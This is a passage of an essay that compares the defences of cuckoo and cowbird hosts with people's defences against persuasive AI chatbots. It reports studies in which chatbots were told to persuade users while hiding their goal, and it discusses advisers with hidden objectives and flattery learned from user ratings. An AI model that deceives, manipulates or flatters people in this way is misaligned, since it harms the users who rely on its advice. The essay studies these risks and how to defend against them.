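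### When a defence pays

Compare a host that inspects its eggs and rejects suspicious ones with a host that accepts everything. Let p be the parasitism rate, the proportion of nests that contain a cuckoo egg. In those nests, the defending host gains a benefit B whenever it makes a hit, which happens with probability h. In the remaining nests it pays a cost C whenever it raises a false alarm, which happens with probability f. Its average gain from defending is

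phB − (1 − p)fC

and this is above zero when

p/(1 − p) > fC/(hB).

The left side is the odds that a nest is parasitised. The right side rises when false alarms are more frequent or more harmful, and falls when hits are more frequent or more beneficial.

In an invented case with h = 0.6, f = 0.2, B = 2 and C = 1, the right side is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, so defence benefits the host if cuckoos parasitise more than 14 per cent of nests. If the cuckoo's eggs then become better mimics, so that h falls to 0.4 and f rises to 0.3, the break-even rate rises to 27 per cent. At an actual rate of 20 per cent, defence would have benefited the host before this change but would do more harm than good after it, even though the host would still catch two cuckoo eggs in every five.

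| Change from the starting case | h | f | Break-even parasitism rate | Average gain when p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14% | 0.15 |
| Better mimicry | 0.4 | 0.3 | 27% | −0.025 |
| Lower threshold, same discrimination | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Better discrimination | 0.8 | 0.2 | 11% | 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same hit rate. With a quarter of nests parasitised, better discrimination makes the host better off, while the lower threshold makes it worse off than at the start. The lower threshold would help only if cuckoos parasitised more than a third of nests.

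The same reasoning gives a rule for a single egg. If q is the chance that the egg is a cuckoo's, the host does better to reject it when qB > (1 − q)C, or equivalently when q > C/(B + C). With the numbers above, the host should reject an egg that is more than one-third likely to be foreign. That chance depends on how the egg looks and how common cuckoos are. Lynn (2005) lists the same factors for predators choosing prey: the relative abundance of the two prey types, the distributions of their appearance, and what the predator gains or loses by attacking.

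### The reed warbler's costs

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik did a calculation like this with real numbers in 1996, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies 1999) sets it out. A reed warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own if no cuckoo lays in its nest and loses them all if one does, because the cuckoo chick ejects them.

A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and then it too gets nothing. The other 70 per cent of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but breaks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. Overall, it is left with an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. The calculation assumes that a warbler with no cuckoo egg in its nest still makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does, which leaves an average of about 3.6.

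Rejection is therefore better in a parasitised nest (1.75 against 0), and acceptance is better in an unparasitised one (4 against 3.6). The published break-even rate of parasitism is 19 per cent, but the 3.6 is rounded from 3.64, and using 3.64 gives about 17 per cent.

Actual parasitism was mostly lower than that. Davies gives 22 per cent for the Cambridgeshire study sites in 1985, 9 per cent in 1986, and 6 per cent for Britain as a whole. Consistent with this, the warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs and 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs. Accepting a cuckoo egg may be a reasonable bet, but that doesn't settle whether acceptance is a stable end point or a stage on the way to rejection.

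The false-alarm rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Reed warbler eggs vary within a clutch, and *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* points out that this makes it hard for the birds to set a rejection rule that is neither too strict nor too lax. But they may not reject their own eggs as often as the calculation assumes when no cuckoo has visited.

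Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, checked nests daily in eight populations of cuckoo hosts. They counted single eggs that vanished from unparasitised nests and treated every one as a mistaken rejection. This overstates the error rate, because eggs also vanish through jostling and predators. Even so, losses were 7 to 7.4 per cent in great reed warblers and reed warblers, and under 1 per cent in the other species. For most populations, rejection would be worthwhile if the parasitism rate exceeded a break-even point of between 0 and 1.2 per cent.

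Reed warblers in Spain were the exception. Actual parasitism was 2 per cent, below their break-even rate, which was somewhere between 2.9 and 23.3 per cent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the birds can reject eggs. If only a few can, those few must have made all the mistakes, so rejecting does each of them more harm.

The calculation by Stokke and colleagues also assumes that a rejecting host gets rid of every cuckoo egg and breaks none of its own, which is too optimistic if the mimicry is good, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that false alarms seriously harm reed warblers facing good mimicry but do little harm to many other hosts. The conclusions can also depend heavily on measuring what targets do when no deceiver is present, which will matter again when the targets are people.

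### Suspicion at the right moment

A host can do better by being suspicious only when it has a reason to be. When Davies and colleagues put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest before adding a well-matched egg, reed warblers rejected the egg 56 per cent of the time. Thorogood and Davies give a lower figure for the 1985 and 1986 experiments, 9 of 23 nests (39 per cent), but this is still far above the 1 in 25 at nests where the birds had seen no cuckoo.

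Seeing the stuffed cuckoo gave the birds evidence that their nest held a foreign egg, but didn't help them identify which one it was. A bird applying the rule above should therefore have needed less evidence from the egg itself, so its threshold fell while its discrimination stayed the same. But a bird that responds to cuckoos makes its extra rejections in nests that are more likely to contain a foreign egg, so over a whole season it could have more hits for the same number of false alarms. The hosts' response to seeing a cuckoo helps explain why a cuckoo lays within seconds, usually in the afternoon when the hosts are more likely to be away.

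Davies notes that seeing a cuckoo doesn't prove parasitism, because cuckoos sometimes visit a nest just to inspect it. If it were proof, the warblers should have rejected every time.

The effect also disappeared at Wicken Fen as cuckoos became rare. In 1997, the birds rejected 5 of 30 well-matched eggs after seeing a cuckoo and 6 of 39 without seeing one. In 2012, the figures were 1 of 14 and 3 of 26. These samples are small, but the sight of a cuckoo, which had produced a large response in the 1980s, no longer produced a detectable one.

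Great reed warblers may not use the sight of a cuckoo at all when deciding whether to reject an egg. According to the dataset for *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue for parasitic egg rejection*, video of 70 nests showed no increase in rejection when the birds had seen the cuckoo, even repeatedly. Rejection depended on how well the egg's background colour matched that of the warblers' own eggs. The researchers suggest that the sight of a cuckoo may be too unreliable to act on, since many visits don't lead to an egg. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo*, the manuscript of the same study, cites two earlier experiments that pointed the other way, in which hosts that had seen a parasite rejected poorly matched eggs more often than well-matched ones.

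Past experience can also shift the threshold. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers rejected near-perfect forgeries more often if they had first met an obvious one. Birds without that experience typically accepted the near-perfect ones.

### Prinias and the harmless weaver

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African songbird, has a harder problem, because the parasite itself looks harmless. Female cuckoo finches, which lay in prinia nests, closely resemble the females of several common and harmless weaver birds, including the southern red bishop. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, tested in Zambia whether prinias can tell cuckoo finches from these weavers.

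Researchers showed each of 15 prinia pairs four preserved birds near the nest: a male and a female cuckoo finch, and a male and a female bishop. The prinias attacked and scolded the two females equally, and far more than either male. The researchers then showed one bird to each of 51 other pairs and swapped a prinia egg from another nest into the clutch. The pairs rejected an egg at 58.2 per cent of nests after a female cuckoo finch, at 62.5 per cent after a female bishop, and at 38.9 per cent after a male bishop.

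The mimicry worked in that the prinias couldn't tell cuckoo finches from bishops, but it didn't help the cuckoo finch at this site, because the prinias treated every bird that looked like a cuckoo finch as one. With this generalised defence, the prinias threw out one of their own eggs in 2 of the 16 trials with a female bishop. The test probably understates the harm from false alarms in one respect, because the researchers always added a foreign egg. After an ordinary visit from a bishop, there would usually be no foreign egg to reject.

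About 19 per cent of prinia nests at the site suffer a parasitism attempt each year, which may be enough to make the false alarms worthwhile. Feeney and colleagues expect prinias to react less to both kinds of female where parasitism is rarer, and the disguise should start to benefit the parasite there.

The human equivalent is to distrust anything that resembles a known threat, such as any unexpected call from a bank. Someone who does this can be safe from impostors without learning to recognise one. Whether this is sensible depends on how many of the calls are real and what happens to people who ignore the real ones.

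### When a poor copy is good enough

Many harmless flies look only roughly like wasps. One explanation is that their predators can't see the difference. Another is that they can see it, but acting on it is too risky.

The rule for a single signal shows how the second explanation works. A bird that sees an insect with a wasp's warning colours can avoid it or attack. Suppose a harmless insect provides 1 unit of benefit as a meal, and attacking a real wasp does the bird 10 units of harm. The bird should attack only if it is more than 10/11, or 91 per cent, sure that the insect is harmless. A fly therefore survives even if the bird is 80 per cent sure it is a fly. If a sting did only 1 unit of harm, the bird should attack whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, and it would eat the same fly.

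In *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, Sherratt (2002) used a signal detection model to show that, beyond a certain point, there is little or no selection for a closer resemblance if the species being mimicked is very harmful to attack, or if the mimic has little food value or is rare. A vague likeness to a very dangerous species usually gives good protection, while a mimic of a slightly unpleasant one has to be much more accurate.

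*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (2025) describes how researchers blended 3D images of real flies and wasps, printed the results in full colour, and offered them to predators. Birds learned to tell the prints apart by subtle differences, though they were better with colour and size than with pattern and shape. Crab spiders and mantises were worse at telling them apart.

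For birds, this makes poor eyesight a less convincing explanation of poor mimicry, and the consequences of a mistake a more plausible one. For a fly that mainly has to avoid crab spiders, the spiders' poor discrimination may be a sufficient explanation. The printed insects also gained no special protection from resembling several originals at once. In Sherratt's model, that kind of compromise is an advantage only where the originals live in different places or appear at different times.

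An AI persuader can exploit the same asymmetry. A message that says a thief is emptying your bank account gets attention even if it seems a little odd, because ignoring a genuine one could be ruinous. Judging AI persuaders by how closely they imitate a real banker or doctor would therefore underestimate those that make frightening claims. The asymmetry also suggests protecting people by reducing what they lose by doubting a genuine message. A person who can hang up and ring the number on the back of their card loses very little by treating a real call as fake.

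### Warnings and labels for chatbots

For a person using chatbots, p is the share of conversations in which the system is trying to mislead them. When that share is small, scepticism is worthwhile only if being deceived is much more harmful than refusing good advice. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is deceptive and the person has the starting hit and false-alarm rates from the table, 0.6 and 0.2. Being deceived would then have to be more than 33 times as harmful. That could easily be true of advice about a pension, but probably not of advice about where to have lunch.

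Warnings are meant to change how people weigh missed deceptions against false alarms. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. They warned participants that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. Participants then talked with an AI system instructed to change their views.

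In the first of two experiments, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by a pooled 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). In absolute terms, the pooled reduction was only 2.06 points on a 100-point scale.

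The second experiment also included a more specific warning, which added the direction the system would argue in. It worked about as well as the general one. Perhaps people who read a general warning just before a chat assume it is about that chat.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared warning people that a chatbot is an AI with also warning them that it is trying to persuade them. In the study, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third saw the same label plus the chatbot's goal, most of its instructions, and a statement that it would try to hide its goal.

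| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 per cent of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new reason to be suspicious. The label resembles the disclosure that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required of chatbots since 2 August 2026.

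When the chatbot's intent was disclosed, people argued against it more in their heads, rated it as more manipulative and felt colder towards it, although they were hardly any angrier. Every participant had heard that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so the disclosure affected even people who already had some idea of the chatbot's position. Disclosure still left half of the persuasive effect, and people who had just read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion moved 6.3 points towards its position.

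The disclosure works rather like the stuffed cuckoo on the nest. It gives the person a reason to check the chatbot's statements in that conversation, but doesn't identify which ones are misleading.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Neither experiment can show whether the warnings made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just lowered their threshold for suspicion, because every chatbot in both was a persuader. There was no honest adviser for people to reject by mistake, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

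Resisting persuasion also isn't quite the same as detecting deception. Both experiments measured how far people's views moved, so someone who ignored a true and relevant statistic counts the same as someone who saw through a misleading one. Orchinik and Rand note that the political issues they used typically have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides.

Orchinik and Rand do have one piece of evidence that the warning was targeted. People's general trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. That makes a large loss of general trust unlikely. But people can keep the same opinion of AI in general and still discount an honest answer they receive just after reading a warning. Reed warblers similarly throw out more eggs after seeing a cuckoo. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning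 rather than more sceptical in general.

The extra arguing that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found may or may not help people tell good arguments from bad ones. It helps if people find more flaws in bad arguments. If they find flaws in whatever they have decided to resist, it only lowers their threshold for rejecting an argument.

A warning could do a lot of harm if it only lowers people's threshold for suspicion. As an invented example, suppose a person gets advice from chatbots in 100 conversations, and in 5 of them the chatbot is working against the person. A warning on every conversation raises the share of deceptions they resist from 0.6 to 0.8, and the share of good advice they refuse from 0.2 to 0.4. They resist one more deception and refuse 19 more pieces of good advice. Some of that advice could matter a great deal. For example, AI systems have talked people out of conspiracy theories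 using accurate information, and a warning that makes people resist persuasion might also leave them believing the conspiracy theory.

A disclosure of intent can avoid this problem if it appears only on systems that are trying to persuade. People could then be wary of those systems and relaxed about the rest, and labels and people together would discriminate better even if nobody's judgement improved. But somebody has to apply the labels honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the disclosure made people judge the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has a strong reason to leave it off. If most honest persuaders carried the label, a dishonest one without it might look safer than it does now. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

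### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment could settle the question by including honest advisers. Researchers would give people a series of decisions with a known better answer, such as choosing between two loans, and an AI adviser for each. Some advisers would recommend the better option. Others, like those in Sabour and colleagues' study, would have a hidden objective to promote the worse one. Half of the participants would see a warning first, and none would know which kind of adviser they had.

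The hit rate is then how often people reject advice to take the worse option, and the false-alarm rate is how often they reject advice to take the better one. If the warning only lowers the threshold, both rates will rise and d′ will stay the same, but d′ will rise if the warning improves discrimination. Asking people to rate their suspicion on a scale, as well as recording their choices, would give several points on the trade-off instead of one and make the comparison depend less on the assumption of two equal humps.

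The researchers should also vary the proportion of advisers who are dishonest. A warning that helps when half of them are dishonest could easily do harm when only one in twenty is, and the lower proportion is likely to be closer to most people's experience of a general-purpose assistant. If every adviser in an experiment is dishonest, whichever warning makes people most suspicious will score best.

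Tests of the warning should also include accurate persuasion, in which a system argues hard for something true. Any defence that responds to persuasive style will raise a false alarm in this case, much as a harmless female bishop sets off the prinia's defences.

### Warnings that wear out

Both experiments on people tested a warning once, before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure. This could happen in at least two ways, which call for different remedies.

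One is habituation, in which repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it, as happened when the babblers heard the same drongo alarm repeatedly. If people habituate in the same way, designers could periodically change a warning's wording or appearance.

The other is that people learn the warning is uninformative. A banner that appears on every chatbot is no more likely to appear on a deceptive one than on an honest one, so seeing it shouldn't change anybody's estimate of the risk. A new design won't help for long, and the warning would be worth heeding only if it were more selective. A cuckoo at the nest may also have been a poor cue for the great reed warblers that didn't respond to it, if too few visits ended with an egg.

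The reed warblers at Wicken Fen stopped responding to the stuffed cuckoo during years in which real cuckoos became scarcer, so over-exposure is an unlikely explanation. Once cuckoos were rare, a single sighting may no longer have justified the risk of rejecting an egg. Similarly, people who rarely meet a deceptive chatbot could come to ignore even an accurate warning, and they would usually lose nothing by doing so.

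A longer version of the adviser experiment could distinguish between these explanations. People would use advisers for several weeks, with warnings on all of them in one group and only on the higher-risk ones in another. Towards the end, some people in each group would see a reworded warning. If their response recovers and lasts, the old wording had lost its effect through repetition. If it recovers briefly or not at all, while the group with selective warnings stays alert, people had learned that the constant warnings were uninformative. If the response to selective warnings fades as well, but only where dishonest advisers are scarce, their rarity is the more likely cause.

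## Telling a slow defence from one that does not pay

The dunnock, a small brown garden bird, lays plain turquoise eggs. The cuckoos that use its nests lay pale brown eggs with dense spots, but the dunnock still sits on them. Davies reports that British cuckoos parasitise dunnocks about as often as they parasitise hosts that have evolved to reject cuckoo eggs, so a shortage of cuckoos can't explain why dunnocks accept the eggs.

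A target that keeps accepting an obvious forgery may not have had time to evolve a defence, which biologists call evolutionary lag. Or the defence may do more harm than good, as rejecting well-matched eggs does when cuckoos are rare. Acceptance is then part of an equilibrium and could last indefinitely. A single season of fieldwork may not distinguish the two, but they lead to opposite forecasts, because acceptance should end with time only if lag is the cause. The same two explanations need to be distinguished when AI systems sway people.

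### Cowbirds and their hosts

The brown-headed cowbird is a brood parasite that lays its eggs in the nests of many North American species. In the 1970s, the biologist Stephen Rothstein tested potential hosts by putting imitation cowbird eggs into their nests. Many species accepted eggs that looked nothing like their own, although Rothstein calculated that they would have left more young by rejecting them. He suggested that these species lacked the genetic variation from which rejection could evolve. Once a rejecting bird appeared, heavy parasitism would spread the trait quickly, so few species would be found with a mix of accepting and rejecting birds.

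Davies's count of later studies fits this. Of 51 cowbird hosts in the Americas, 27 rejected under a quarter of the odd-looking eggs and only 5 rejected an intermediate share. Of 58 cuckoo hosts in Europe and Africa, 15 rejected under a quarter and 17 rejected an intermediate share. Cuckoos usually parasitise a smaller share of nests than cowbirds do, so rejection should spread more slowly among their hosts, and more species should be at an intermediate level at any one time.

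The best evidence for lag comes from the cowbird's history. Over the past 200 years, people have cleared forests and cowbirds have spread into the new farmland and forest edges. Grassland and scrub birds are therefore old hosts, and many forest birds are new ones. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein in which old hosts rejected more strongly than new hosts, even after allowing for how many young a parasitised nest loses. The old hosts that lose the most young also reject the most, but the analysis found no such pattern among new hosts, as we would expect if they haven't had time to adapt. Grassland and forest birds also differ in other ways, so the comparison is less conclusive than an experiment.

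### When acceptance can last

The argument for equilibrium begins with birds learning what their own eggs look like. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi proposed in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (1992) that this learning could keep some hosts accepting cuckoo eggs indefinitely. If a cuckoo lays in a young bird's first nest, the bird learns the cuckoo's egg as one of its own and accepts eggs like it from then on. This mistake, called misimprinting, may explain why young birds are more likely than older ones to accept odd eggs. A bird that learned a narrower range of eggs might avoid some of these errors, but would risk throwing out its own eggs when they vary.

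Rejection can also become less useful as it spreads. In a mathematical model by Takasu and colleagues, which Davies summarises, the cuckoo population falls as rejection spreads among the hosts of a specialist cuckoo. Parasitism may then become too rare for rejection to be worthwhile, leaving a stable mixture of birds that reject and birds that accept.

Takasu later extended the model to a parasite with many hosts, such as the cowbird. In the model, the species that suffer most evolve rejection, cowbirds decline, and the remaining species no longer suffer enough to benefit from rejecting eggs. Most species end up either rejecting or accepting, with few in between. Rothstein had explained the same pattern by evolutionary lag, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the accepting species are slow to evolve a defence or wouldn't benefit from one.

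Other equilibrium explanations apply only to particular hosts. Birds with small bills may be unable to lift a thick-shelled cowbird egg, and deserting the nest could be worse than accepting the egg. Great spotted cuckoos may destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs, and Davies cites experimental evidence for this.

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If the defence is late | If the defence does not pay |
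|---|---|---|
| Present payoffs | Rejecting would leave more young | Accepting leaves at least as many young |
| Old and new hosts with similar losses | Old hosts reject more | Both reject about equally |
| Differences in losses among hosts | Predict rejection only among old hosts | Predict rejection among old and new hosts |
| Many generations of steady parasitism | Rejection increases | Rejection stays about the same |

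Davies concludes that nature probably contains both systems at equilibrium and systems still changing. He suggests a further test using the cuckoo races that specialise in different hosts. If lag is important, the races that separated most recently should have the least discriminating hosts and the poorest egg mimicry.

### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

For years, rejecting cuckoo chicks looked like the clearest example of a defence that would do hosts more harm than good. In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, Lotem (1993) argued that hosts of the common cuckoo would do worse if they learned what their chicks look like. The cuckoo chick throws everything else out of the nest, so a bird parasitised in its first season would have only the cuckoo to learn from and would then reject its own chicks in later seasons.

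A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a cuckoo parasitises a nest with probability p each season. Let B be the value of a brood of the host's own chicks, and r the value of what the host can still gain by rejecting a cuckoo chick, such as time to nest again. We can then compare a host that learns from its first brood with one that feeds any chick it finds.

In a later season, the learner comes out ahead by r if its first nest had no cuckoo and this one does. That has probability (1 − p)p. It falls behind by B if its first nest had a cuckoo and this one doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). In all other cases the two birds do equally well. The learner's average advantage in each later season is therefore

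p(1 − p)(r − B)

and learning pays only if r is greater than B. This is unlikely, because the host's own brood is usually already dead by the time it could reject the cuckoo chick. Making cuckoos more or less common changes the size of the disadvantage but doesn't turn it into an advantage.

Learning to recognise eggs is safer. A young bird with a cuckoo egg in its first clutch also sees its own eggs, so it learns to accept both kinds. It gains no defence against that type of cuckoo egg, but it doesn't start rejecting its own.

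### Hosts that reject chicks anyway

Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, studied superb fairy-wrens in Australia, whose egg-stage defences bronze-cuckoos easily evade. The fairy-wrens deserted 40 per cent of nests that held a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their regular parasite, and every nest that held a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally. In experiments, the presence of a single chick prompted desertion, and the chick's begging calls also mattered.

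A host that is wary of a lone chick doesn't need to learn what its chicks look like, so being parasitised in its first season can't teach it the wrong appearance. But this wariness puts its own chick at risk when only one hatches.

The gerygones described earlier, which drag cuckoo chicks out of the nest, avoid a different part of Lotem's problem. If they act before the cuckoo throws out their brood, they save the brood, so r is close or equal to B. They may also have their own chicks in the nest for comparison. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports on fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia, where researchers followed 15 cuckoo chicks from hatching. The hosts threw out all 15 within 24 hours, and the researchers never saw them eject one of their own.

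Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that Lotem's model had too much influence. The model assumes that inexperienced birds can't recognise a parasite, but in many host species first-year breeders do reject foreign eggs. Grim suggests that rejecting chicks may instead bring little benefit because hosts good at rejecting eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick. For instance, if cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests and the host removes four-fifths of their eggs, cuckoo chicks can hatch in at most 4 per cent of nests. Consistent with this, gerygones reject cuckoo chicks but accept natural cuckoo eggs, which are dark and hard to see inside the hosts' domed nests.

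Biologists had also missed some chick rejection because they weren't looking for it. As late as 1999, Davies wrote that hosts of the common cuckoo accept any foreign chick, and Lotem's model neatly explained why. But few studies had followed chicks to fledging, and Grim reports that every recent study that looked for discrimination found some. So even a good argument that a defence wouldn't benefit hosts is weak evidence that they lack it.

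People could face a version of the misimprinting problem. Someone who learns about a subject entirely from one AI system may also learn from it what a fair account sounds like. If the system is biased, a fair account from elsewhere could then seem wrong. This is a conjecture from the model, but if it is right, experience with an AI persuader may not help people who have nothing to compare it with.

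### The case for open but vigilant listeners

Human trust could be a sensible equilibrium. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people can reasonably believe much of what they hear because they also monitor it. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and they compare what they hear with what they already believe. Most of this takes little effort, much as people walking in a crowd avoid collisions without studying everyone around them. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

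Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, develops the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He rejects the idea that human communication is mainly an arms race between manipulators and their victims, and compares it instead to diet. An omnivore can try more foods than a specialist but must also be more careful about poison, so openness and vigilance evolve together. If this is right, people too tired or distracted to evaluate a message should tend to reject it, whereas if people were naturally gullible they would believe it. Mercier also points out that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than people think.

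Some evidence on AI supports this view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the AI systems' claims as accurate. If a listener can't tell which claims are false, then under the rejection rule from the previous section, doubting them all is worthwhile only if believing a false claim is more than about four times as harmful as dismissing a true one. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, which lowers that threshold to about 2.3 times. Whether openness is sensible therefore depends on which system a person is talking to.

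### Vigilance fitted to human speakers

The opposing argument is that people's checks rely on facts about human speakers that may not hold for AI. A person who can produce dozens of specific facts about housing policy has probably studied it, but an AI system can produce them on almost any subject and for either side. A neighbour who lies may lose the trust of everyone in the street, whereas a chatbot can tell each user something different in private. And a user who asks what the speaker stands to gain may not know who set the system's goal.

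Experiments offer some support for the point about facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of the experiments with debaters and canvassers, compares the average number of checkable claims per conversation with the average change in opinion in 13 human and AI conditions. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in opinion change between conditions, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

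The audiences were also poor at noticing falsehoods. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when a larger share of the claims was false (r = 0.05). People who heard more claims tended to feel better informed afterwards, and this link was just as strong for false claims as for true ones.

These results fit poorly with Sperber and Mercier's account, but they don't show that people are worse at judging AI than at judging other people. The comparison also included human persuaders, and nobody told the audience whether they were talking to a person or an AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. People may be bad at checking factual claims typed by any stranger, human or AI, especially when they have little to lose by being wrong.

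People usually have to discover that someone deceived them before they can learn from it, which may also keep a human defence from developing. This obstacle has no close equivalent in evolution, because natural selection can favour a bird that rejects cuckoo eggs even if the bird never finds out what it has avoided. A buyer may notice an unwanted subscription on a bank statement, but a person who has accepted a misleading argument about immigration may never find out that it was misleading. Their defence could stay weak even though a stronger one would benefit them and they have had years to learn it.

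Researchers could still apply the comparison between old and new cowbird hosts to people with long and short experience of AI persuaders. If the experienced people resist most where deception would harm them most, they are probably learning. Researchers would also have to account for other differences between people who choose to use AI systems for years and those who don't.

### Life, dinner and the speed of change

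The life-dinner principle implies that selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits than in foxes, because a rabbit has more to lose in a chase. People often use the principle to predict which side in an arms race will adapt faster.

But stronger selection doesn't guarantee faster evolution. In the breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, R = h²S, where R is the change in a trait's average per generation, S is the strength of selection, and h² is the share of the trait's variation due to genetic effects that parents reliably pass on to offspring. The life-dinner principle implies only that S is larger for rabbits than for foxes. If S is 2 for rabbits and 1 for foxes, but h² is 0.1 for rabbits and 0.4 for foxes, the rabbits change by 0.2 per generation and the foxes by 0.4. The rate per year also depends on how many generations each species has in that time.

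Other critics question the principle's account of the stakes. In *Predator-Prey Arms Races* (1999), Brodie and Brodie point to garter snakes that eat highly poisonous newts. A snake that chooses badly can die, so it risks its life as well as a meal. In 1986, Peter Abrams challenged the wider idea of an arms race with mathematical models in which predators don't always do best by investing more in capture when their prey get better at escaping.

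Dawkins added the rare-enemy effect, in which the drawbacks of a defence against a rare enemy may outweigh its benefits, even if meeting that enemy is disastrous. Every cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, but many of a reed warbler's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo.

It is also hard to say who has more at stake when an AI system persuades someone. A seller may depend on persuasion for all its revenue while each customer loses a few pounds, but a customer who moves a pension could lose far more than the seller gains. Flattery that emerges from training on users' ratings may improve without anyone having a stake in it. The principle can help researchers decide where to look, but they still need to measure how fast each side changes.

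### Genetic change and flexible behaviour

The common argument that people can't keep up with AI wrongly compares the months AI systems take to change with the many thousands of years human brains take to evolve. Reed warblers changed their defences within a few decades, and genetic evolution probably had little to do with it.

Between 1985 and 2012, the share of reed warbler pairs at Wicken Fen that mobbed a model cuckoo fell from about 90 per cent to 38 per cent. Most of the fall in egg rejection described earlier had happened by 1997, when the birds rejected 25 per cent of odd-looking eggs. The warblers still mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they hadn't become less aggressive in general.

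Thorogood and Davies give several reasons for attributing this to flexible behaviour. Calculations with a genetic model had shown that the early fall in egg rejection was too fast for genetic change alone. The changes over three decades were no larger than the variation between individuals within a single year. Birds had also changed their behaviour in experiments, with 30 per cent more pairs mobbing cuckoos after seeing their neighbours do it. Finally, the relationship between parasitism and egg rejection at Wicken Fen matched the one among other European populations.

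How finely the birds adjust their defences is less certain. Within 1985 and 1986 alone, the link between local parasitism and egg rejection was not statistically significant. Tolman and colleagues later reported, in the collection *Signals in Avian Brood Parasitism* (2022), that reed warblers do not fine-tune their mobbing during a breeding season.

A flexible defence can return faster than a genetic one, but it needs reliable cues. Cuckoos are secretive, and once they become scarce, fewer and fewer warblers have experience of them. Thorogood and Davies suggest that the remaining experienced birds might help defences spread again if cuckoos returned. Some other host species keep rejecting foreign eggs where there are no parasites, perhaps because doing so does them little harm.

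People's defences against AI persuaders are mostly flexible too. People can learn from a bad experience, heed a warning or copy a cautious friend, and governments can pass laws. In the experiments described earlier, warnings reduced persuasion within minutes, although a new law can take years. If deceptive chatbots became rare, people might relax as the warblers did, and more of them could then face the next deceptive tactic with no experience of being deceived by a chatbot.

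### How long a new tactic works

Even a defence worth adopting leaves people exposed while it spreads. Suppose a new deceptive tactic appears every T days, and an effective defence against each one takes D days to spread. The share of time people are exposed is then D/T, up to a maximum of 1. If D is 60 and T is 180, people are exposed one-third of the time. If D is 60 but T is 30, the next tactic appears before the defence against the last one has spread, so people are always exposed.

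Tactics probably wouldn't arrive on a regular schedule. If they arrive at random with the same average interval, the exposed share is 1 − e^(−D/T), where e is about 2.718. This share is lower than with regular arrivals because some periods of exposure overlap, which leaves gaps elsewhere.

| Days for a defence to spread (D) | Average days between tactics (T) | Exposed share, regular arrivals | Exposed share, random arrivals | Average number of undefended tactics |
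|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 33% | 28% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 180 | 17% | 15% | 0.17 |
| 60 | 30 | 100% | 86% | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 63% | 1 |

The last column shows why faster defences can help even when exposure stays at 100 per cent. If tactics arrive every 30 days, cutting D from 60 to 30 days leaves people still exposed all the time, but to one undefended tactic instead of two.

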